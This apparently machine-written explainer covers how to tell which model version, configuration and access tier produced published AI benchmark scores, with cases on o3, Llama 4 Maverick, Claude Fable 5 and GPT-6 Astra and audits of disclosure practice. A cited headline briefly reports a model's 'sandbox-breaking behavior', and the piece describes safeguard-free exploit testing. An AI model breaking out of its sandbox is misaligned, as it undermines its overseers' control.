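# Verifying which AI model version was tested in published capability evaluations

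## What does "the model that was tested" mean?

A capability claim is a public statement, usually a score, about what an AI model can do. Developers publish scores when they release a model, academics report them in papers, and benchmark organisations, which maintain fixed sets of tasks and marking rules, list them in public tables. A score often describes a model that readers can use, as most of them assume. But the developer may have tested an earlier version, one without its safety filters, or a setting that nobody can buy, and published the result under the same product name.

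To check such a claim, a reader has to know which model produced the score, what settings it ran with, and who could use that combination. The chain of custody is the evidence that links the model named in an evaluation to the model customers use. Much of the difficulty with that chain arises because "model" can mean several different things.

### Weights and their names

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer saves them from time to time, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints from one training run can differ in ability, and a developer can test several and release one.

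Outsiders rarely see a commercial model's weights. They request the model by name through the provider's API, the interface that lets other software call it. The name may identify a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. Aliases and snapshot names can look alike. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation.

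The same alias can refer to different models over time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced the name `deepseek-chat`, which DeepSeek kept in service while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. An undated score for `deepseek-chat` could belong to any of them. A family name such as "GPT-5" is even less specific because it refers to a whole product line.

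Some model names are hard to classify as snapshots or aliases. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version of a model, then lists a single undated name, `gpt-6-astra`, under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases. OpenAI labels it the default snapshot, but customers have to trust that the name will still lead to the same weights in a year.

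A hash would be a more reliable identifier. It is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that an evaluator who records it can later check that the company is serving the same version. Attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which software and data it is running, extends the idea to the machine that answers the request.

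### The settings around the weights

The configuration is everything else that shapes a test result. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's request arrives. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, look for misuse and can stop the main model from answering. A router determines where each request goes. Reasoning effort sets how much work the model does before answering. Tools let the model search the web, run code or operate a computer. The harness, which many authors call a "scaffold", is the software that feeds the model tasks, gives it those tools and manages its memory.

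Any of these can change while the snapshot stays the same. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but warns of possible changes to the router, the classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. If a model starts to behave differently under the same ID, the company says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers:

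- Model-layer changes alter the weights, through further training, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or quantization, which stores the numbers at lower precision.
- System-layer changes affect the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, tool access, routing, the computing budget for an answer, or the tokenizer that cuts text into units for the model.
- Surface-layer changes are differences between the places where people meet the model, such as a chatbot and an API, and swaps of one model for another in the middle of a session.

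A change in any layer is a silent update if it materially affects the system's behaviour and the provider does not publicly disclose it. This includes an unannounced change to a safety classifier that leaves the weights untouched, but not new weights released with a version number and a release note. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance frameworks apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer.

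The system layer can change a score a great deal. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on an internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with Auto-review, an automatic check on the agent's actions.

### Who could use it

The access tier records who could use the tested version and on what terms. Current announcements contain at least six kinds:

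- General release: Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
- Higher subscription: GPT-6 Astra Pro comes with ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, while Plus subscribers get Astra without it.
- Vetted access: security teams and life scientists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes.
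- Research environment: OpenAI ran some of its launch evaluations in a research setup of its own.
- Internal only: Anthropic credited new results on lattice cryptography, a way of protecting data, to "unreleased Claude models", as reported in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*.
- Safeguards removed: OpenAI tested Astra without production safeguards on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The version on sale at launch refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits.

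Version and access tier are separate facts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap can be much larger in other subjects. When Anthropic launched the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it reported that classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's offensive cyber tasks.

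The company also planned a tier for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. It would then offer the same weights on three different terms. Anthropic's documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, lists two identifiers, `claude-fable-5` and `claude-mythos-5`. Both refer to the same model, whereas DeepSeek used the single name `deepseek-chat` for many models.

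Safeguards can also send requests to a second model. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named, for some or all requests. Fallback means handing a request to a different, usually weaker, model, and Anthropic tells users when it happens. With Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

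At the June launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That average covers every kind of use, so it is a poor guide to a biology benchmark, because most biology and chemistry requests triggered a fallback. In the API, a blocked request is returned as a refusal unless the developer has set up a retry on another model. One tester can therefore measure Fable 5 alone, with its refusals counted as failures, while another who sends the same questions to `claude-fable-5` measures a combination of Fable 5 and Opus, with Opus answering the blocked requests.

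### The notes under the GPT-6 Astra scores

Careful readers can find some of this information on OpenAI's launch page for Astra. Below the tables, OpenAI explains that scores are "the maximum at any effort" and that it ran the GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its API. It adds that output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and available tools differ.

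Customers can set Astra's reasoning effort to one of five levels, from low to max. Each published figure is the best that OpenAI obtained at any level it tried. OpenAI doesn't say which level produced each figure or whether it was the same from row to row, so the figures don't show what a customer would get at a lower level. Picking the highest of several noisy results also tends to slightly overstate a model's performance, even when the levels are equally good.

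The note on the test environment has a similar gap, because OpenAI does not mark which scores came from the API and which from the research setup. A developer who calls `gpt-6-astra` at the right effort could reasonably hope to reproduce an API score, but cannot tell which scores in the tables those are. The numbers are a rougher guide for someone using ChatGPT, and OpenAI gives no measurement to support its estimate of "slightly". The tables also have no column for Astra Pro.

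OpenAI's tables also compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says "Sol" there means the version in the API, in its coding agent Codex and in ChatGPT Work. The version in ChatGPT Chat is slightly different, and OpenAI does not explain whether the difference is in the weights or the settings. A Chat user therefore can't work out how much better Astra will be just by subtracting Sol's scores from Astra's. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the launch, the scores for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested when it released them. OpenAI has also since corrected some of Astra's scores.

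Other footnotes concern the harness, the software that runs the test. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that changes two settings. OpenAI says the changes better match real-world performance. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI added instructions similar to some of those in Codex. On a new set of ExploitBench tasks, Sol scored 5.5% when the harness limited it to 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

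The column headed "Claude Fable 5.1" is the oddest part of the page:

| Benchmark | Score under "Claude Fable 5.1" | What OpenAI discloses about the model tested |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 31.4% | No special note |
| HealthBench Professional | 58.1% | Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 answering where Fable refused |
| ExploitGym | 30.4% | Mythos, which has fewer safeguards |

This information appears only in the footnotes, so anyone who copies the table without them leaves it out. Anthropic's own table for Fable 5.2 also lists some Mythos scores in the Fable column, but labels them in the cell.

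### How far the harness and the host move a score

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, has measured how much scores change when the same model runs in a different harness, the software around the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing tasks from Python projects, switching harnesses changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, by up to 15. Differences this large can easily change how models rank on coding tests of this kind.

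The wording of the prompt mattered much less. Epoch tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, varying the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls randomness). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that Epoch could not distinguish from chance on so small a test.

These figures come from 2025 models, and Epoch found that the harness matters most for weaker ones, so the gap may be narrower for today's best. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on its material. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark "Flawed". These faults weaken the test as a measure of coding skill more than they weaken a comparison between two harnesses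 running the same model on the same tasks.

There is no single correct harness. The Center for AI Safety tests every model on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, in the same plain command-line harness to keep the comparison fair (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Epoch accepts that approach for ranking models, but holds that finding the limit of what a model can do requires a leading product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The two approaches can produce different scores for the same snapshot, and both scores can be accurate.

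Scores varied even more with the choice of host. Many companies can serve a model whose weights are public, and Epoch ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through a range of these hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart from Epoch in which the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at Together and through Fireworks' own API, but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud.

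Much of that spread comes from bad service. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for scores on its public benchmark site. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated replies, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Fireworks had such problems when Epoch reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence that anyone altered GLM-4.6, but they strongly suggest that a score is hard to interpret if the host and route aren't named.

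Even the machine used for testing can affect a model's score. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, using the same harness but six different levels of computing resources. Success rates rose with more resources, mainly because fewer runs failed from infrastructure errors.

One easily missed fault occurred when Epoch called gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter. The reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who labelled that score "high effort" would have accurately reported the setting they requested but misreported the configuration they tested.

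## When has the tested model differed from the one people could use?

Four launches between December 2024 and September 2026, two by OpenAI and one each by Meta and Anthropic, led to public disputes over which model had produced a reported score. All three companies had disclosed at least part of what they tested. Outsiders learned more by running the released model, searching logs or comparing archived copies of a web page.

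### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024, almost four months before releasing it. A headline result was on FrontierMath, a set of original, very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of them, compared with a previous best of about 2%.

Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said during the livestream that o3 scored above 25% in internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, for example to reason for longer or to make many attempts. OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score for o3, 10% or less, and OpenAI did not explain how the two runs differed.

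OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result for the released model, about 10%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model released alongside o3, scored higher.

Epoch did not conclude that OpenAI had misreported anything. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more test-time compute. The problems may also have differed, since FrontierMath had 180 problems in the November 2024 version and 290 in the one Epoch used. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, concluded that readers should look up the version numbers of both the test and the model.

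Epoch had already found a similar gap with o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% with its own harness. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes a comment in which Epoch gave much the same explanations and added that it lacked "full insight into their methods". The 15-point gap for o3 was therefore not enough to prove that OpenAI had tested a different model.

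The proof came from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. OpenAI had invited it to test o3 before the December announcement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on 100 semi-private puzzles, at computing levels that OpenAI chose. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize now estimates that the second run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, based on the price of the later o3-pro.

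When OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize added a notice to its earlier report saying OpenAI had confirmed that the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the tested December version "o3-preview" and lists the differences. The released o3 was a different model, accepted images as well as text, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI did not offer customers the level of computing used in the December test. It had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released o3 on them.

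ARC Prize also said that every released tier of o3 was smaller than the version it had tested. OpenAI had confirmed the smaller size to ARC Prize, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

In April, the released o3 scored 41% on the same semi-private puzzle set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 76% and 88% that ARC Prize had listed as "low compute" and "high compute" in December, because the December labels referred to the number of attempts and the April ones to how long the model reasoned. At high effort, the April setting closest to the December runs, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier.

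Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave the company's public explanation. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Zhou said OpenAI had optimised the production model for speed, cost and everyday usefulness, so its results could differ from those of the December demo.

This shows that the December and April models had different weights, but not how much of the fall from 25% to 10% was due to the weights. It is now hard to see how anyone outside OpenAI could find out. OpenAI never put o3-preview on sale, and a notice on OpenAI's launch page (2025) now lists the released o3 as deprecated in the API. The test has also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

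FrontierMath had another weakness, which commentators often confused with the question of which version was tested. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem set that Epoch was still finalising. Training on those problems would have inflated o3's score whichever version OpenAI ran, so publishing the checkpoint's name would not have shown whether this had happened.

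### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

OpenAI announced a score for o3 and later released a different model. Meta published a score for one version of a model and released a different version on the same day. On April 5, 2025, it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with weights that anyone could download. In its list of highlights, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had a chess-style rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public site where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. Two items later, Meta invites readers to download Maverick without warning them that the download is a different version.

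The experimental version, listed as `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, was second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who tried the downloadable version soon noticed that it lacked the Arena model's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Testers also pointed to a label, quoted in heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that described the Arena model as optimised for conversation.

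On April 8, LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the paired comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental Maverick's answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena's Style Control setting tries to remove the effect of length and formatting from the ranking. With it on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, which suggests that style explained some of its success but far from all of it.

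LMArena then added the downloadable version, which stood in 32nd place by April 12. The Decoder pointed out that many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The thirty-place drop therefore doesn't mean that the downloadable model was much worse for most work.

Meta told the press that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models at the time, but its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, faulted Meta for not making it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies afterwards. Meta had used the word "experimental" in its post and on the leaderboard, but it left out the fact readers most needed, that the experimental model was not the one people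 could use.

In the same week, people also made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied it, saying that "we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality people were seeing on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly. Marking rules also affected scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, had been rejecting answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, its overall score for Scout rose from 36 to 43, and its score for Maverick rose from 49 to 50.

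Meta admitted using a variant but denied training on test sets. The two issues are easy to confuse because both can produce a flattering score, but the LMArena comparisons are evidence only about the variant.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times around the turn of 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This implies that Meta chose variants for other tests besides Arena, but it does not support the charge of training on test questions. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was not one of the people who built the model, and he was leaving on poor terms. He had recently said that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't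 tell a researcher like me what to do*. His remark is good evidence that people inside Meta regarded the practice as misleading, but weaker evidence about which scores it affected.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights, so the confusion over Fable 5 did not involve unreleased weights. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. It also announced that it would send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

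Independent testers therefore knew that a substitution could happen, but had difficulty finding out when it had. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, explains that classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went automatically to Opus 4.8. These apps included Claude Code, which some evaluators used as their harness. Claude Code recorded the switch as a separate event in its log but did not mark the answer itself, so a tester who saved only the answers would have attributed those from Opus to Fable.

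The switch could also happen partway through a task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 when the classifiers flagged something, so a single result could contain work by both models. The API was more transparent because it returned a refusal unless the tester had set up fallback.

*Behold Mythos!*, an earlier report on the launch, mentions another safeguard, in which Fable 5 gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. If Fable 5 itself produced those answers, they would not have appeared in a search of the logs for switches to Opus.

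Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published Fable 5's scores both with fallback, where Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and with refusals counted as failures. The score on its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with fallback to 74.92% without. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, which ranked second, and 55.56% without it, which ranked 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists GPQA among the four benchmarks that fallback affected most, and gives a high rate of refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity, as the reason for enabling it.

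Anthropic's own GPQA Diamond score for Mythos 5 was 94.1%, according to R&D World. This is the best guide to what the underlying model can do. Customers' scores involve the same weights, but those who have set up fallback can expect about 93%, with many answers supplied by a different model, and those who haven't can expect about 56%. Most of that loss comes from refusals rather than mistakes in science.

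Other testers made other choices:

- Artificial Analysis counted fallback answers as part of Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Anthropic's lower figure, under 5%, counted sessions of ordinary use.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 had finished alone from the rest. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone, where GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Including the tasks that Opus 4.8 had joined, Fable's rate was 22.0%.
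- ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests at all. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to hand over its private puzzles on those terms.

The launch figures from Anthropic also mixed models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. R&D World attributed the gap to safety refusals, which occurred in 20.9% of Fable's trials. If all those trials had counted as failures, Fable could have scored at most 79.1%, so some must have succeeded, presumably because Opus 4.8 completed the task.

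Anthropic disclosed the arrangement on the first day and defended it on safety grounds. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) summarised the company's reasoning that free access to a model this strong could help people carry out more advanced cyberattacks or build biological weapons. That is a sound reason to restrict the product, but readers can't tell from it which model answered a particular benchmark question. Whoever ran the test had the log that could have shown this.

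Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch, but the problem continued with its successor, Fable 5.1, which had similar safeguards and two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback, and 79.03% if the 23 of 267 tasks that needed fallback are counted as failures. The difference means that about 16 of those 23 tasks were passed at least partly by another model.

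### The revised scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and kept changing the scores on its launch page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through copies saved by the Internet Archive. OpenAI posted the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. It told Forlini that the cause was a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally that it could not disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

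These are the changes that bear most on how the models compare:

| Score on OpenAI's page | First version, September 3 | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
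| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% throughout, so for some hours its lead over Fable 5.1 looked about twice as large as in the first version. Epoch AI lists only 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public, and each of the remaining 41 is worth about 2.4 points. OpenAI's percentages fit 40 solved problems for Astra, and 36, then 32, then 34 for Fable 5.1, so the drop of nearly ten points between Fable 5.1's first two scores was a difference of four problems.

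The ExploitBench figure most clearly concerns the version tested. Sol's score on this cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% on the first page to 11.5% on the second. OpenAI told Forlini that it was looking into going back to 5.5%, because the higher score reflected a reasoning level that is not commercially available for Sol.

The higher figure for Sol made Astra's improvement look smaller, which counts against the idea that OpenAI changed every number in its own favour. OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, by one to two points.

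OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run", and that the corrections were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform. Such variation plausibly explains a coding score that rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it is a less convincing explanation for a hallucination rate that halved and then returned to its old value within about a day. OpenAI did not say what caused each change. Since it listed the checkpoint as a source of variation, the figures on the page may not all have come from the same weights.

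Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the final days before a launch, and that scores change as a result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They said that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that doing so helps its marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card has barely any detail on the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

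The two views are compatible, because late changes can be routine and still leave readers unable to tell a correction from a more flattering rerun. To address this, Chen proposed that a company that revises a score should report what changed in the test. OpenAI has done this before. In a one-sentence note at the foot of its April 2025 page for o3, it reported updating two scores on launch day to reflect a change in the system prompt, so readers don't have to search an archive to find the revision.

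### What differed in each case

The four cases fall into different places once weights, configuration and access tier are separated:

| Score | Weights | Configuration | Who could use the tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 25.2% on FrontierMath | Different from the released o3 | Much more computing | OpenAI and invited testers |
| Maverick, 1417 on LMArena | Almost certainly different | Tuned for chat; other settings unknown | Visitors to LMArena, but not people who downloaded Maverick |
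| Fable 5, 93.18% on GPQA Diamond | A mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | Fallback switched on | All users while Fable 5 was on sale |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5% on ExploitBench | No known difference | A reasoning level not on sale for Sol | OpenAI only, at that reasoning level |

The entry for Maverick's weights is an inference. Meta and LMArena both described the Arena model as customised, but neither said exactly how. A system prompt alone could change a model's style, but further training is more likely because testers could not reproduce the Arena results on other platforms, even with the system prompt Meta recommended.

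The size of a gap between scores is a poor clue to its cause. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a test of AI agents that deal with simulated users, differed by 23 points depending only on which programming interface the tester used to reach the model. That gap is bigger than the one between o3's two FrontierMath scores, and it required no change to the model's weights. OpenAI's confirmation to ARC Prize settled the o3 case, and a company statement to a reporter settled the Sol case.

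Publishing a hash of the tested weights would have helped in only some of these cases. If the Arena model's weights differed from those of the Maverick download, anyone with the download could have found the mismatch within minutes. For o3, published hashes of both versions would have shown the change without a statement from OpenAI. Hashes would not have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, or Sol at one reasoning level from Sol at another, because the weights were the same in each case.

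## How often do published evaluations identify the version tested?

Most published evaluations name a model, but few give enough detail to identify the exact version and settings behind a score. Two studies from 2026 give the best evidence. Abraham and Bucknall examined what AI companies disclose about the models they serve, and *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor) examined academic papers.

Companies and academics tend to leave out different details about the version tested. A developer can test a checkpoint that nobody outside the company has used, without identifying it in the report. Academics mostly test models that are already on sale, so their readers need to know which snapshot the model's name referred to on the day of the test.

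### What AI companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard is a set of 29 questions about how a company labels its models, announces changes and links its safety evaluations to what customers use. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosting services, including Amazon Bedrock and Together AI, on four separate questions.

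One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source and passage behind each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently, so the study has no measure of how often two raters would agree. Where every company scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples. A zero means they found no public evidence, so the company may still keep good internal records.

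| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Published numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin, or keep using unchanged | 5 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A public way to link an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |

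All nine companies use version numbers in model names, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, so a version number doesn't guarantee that the model behind it will stay the same. Seven companies publish numerical safety results, and six publish safety comparisons between successive versions, so a lack of published evaluations doesn't explain the zero in the table's last row. The companies mostly leave out the label that would connect those results to a particular snapshot.

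Chatbot users get even less information about versions. Seven of the nine companies run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Changelogs help only a little, because the eight companies that keep one use it mainly to record launches and prices. Abraham and Bucknall say in one place that four companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and in another that three do.

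### Can a reader trace an evaluation to the model on sale?

Abraham and Bucknall also tested the chain of custody directly. They took each company's most recent public safety evaluation and tried to connect it to the model the company was serving. A complete chain had to meet three conditions:

1. The document gives a unique identifier for the version tested.
2. Customers can still call that identifier through the API.
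3. The document describes the method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluation.

Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain at any of the nine companies. Even a complete chain would leave some doubt, because the model name in an API response is only the provider's statement. They therefore also looked for a public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use match those in the evaluation, and found none. A developer could name the tested snapshot in one sentence, but proving that it is serving that snapshot takes technical work.

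Anthropic came closest to identifying the version tested. Abraham and Bucknall report that, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. However, some of the card's dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to find the worst a model might do, but it means readers can't assume that every score in the card describes the released model.

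OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is less clear. It gives safety scores for several variants, including `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Developers call GPT-5 through dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to show which snapshots produced the scores. Google, Meta and xAI also used model family names in their reports. These documents describe models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are weak evidence of what companies disclose now.

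Replicate, the host that identifies deployments by hash, scored three out of four on the hosting questions, as did five of the other six hosts. The totals therefore don't reflect Replicate's use of hashes, which may be the most useful difference between these six hosts. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

The host matters even when an evaluation names a snapshot. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September, 143 days later. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. An evaluator using Azure could therefore name the right OpenAI snapshot and still get different answers from someone using OpenAI's API directly.

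### Terms of service that discourage testing

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps by running their own tests, but Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall argue could plausibly cover benchmarking.

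The count of six probably overstates how much testing these terms prevent. Epoch AI, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis openly publish scores for models from companies in this group. Competitors face a more serious risk. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testers partly because of such clauses.

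Cohere's case also shows that a high total can mean little. Cohere earned 63% of the points available to it, the largest share of any company and just ahead of OpenAI, even though it had the most explicit ban on outside benchmarking.

### What academic papers disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor published their audit of academic papers in May 2026 and revised it in September. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of research, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 records dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They kept 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task, such as a medical or legal task, and reported a numerical result. They excluded papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models, so the audit can't show how often developers test one checkpoint and release another.

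If a paper gives an alias instead of a snapshot, the evaluation date may be the only clue to which version was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the 4,766 papers whose full text they could extract gave this date. The rate was 28% in medicine but 5% in coding, and it showed no clear trend from year to year.

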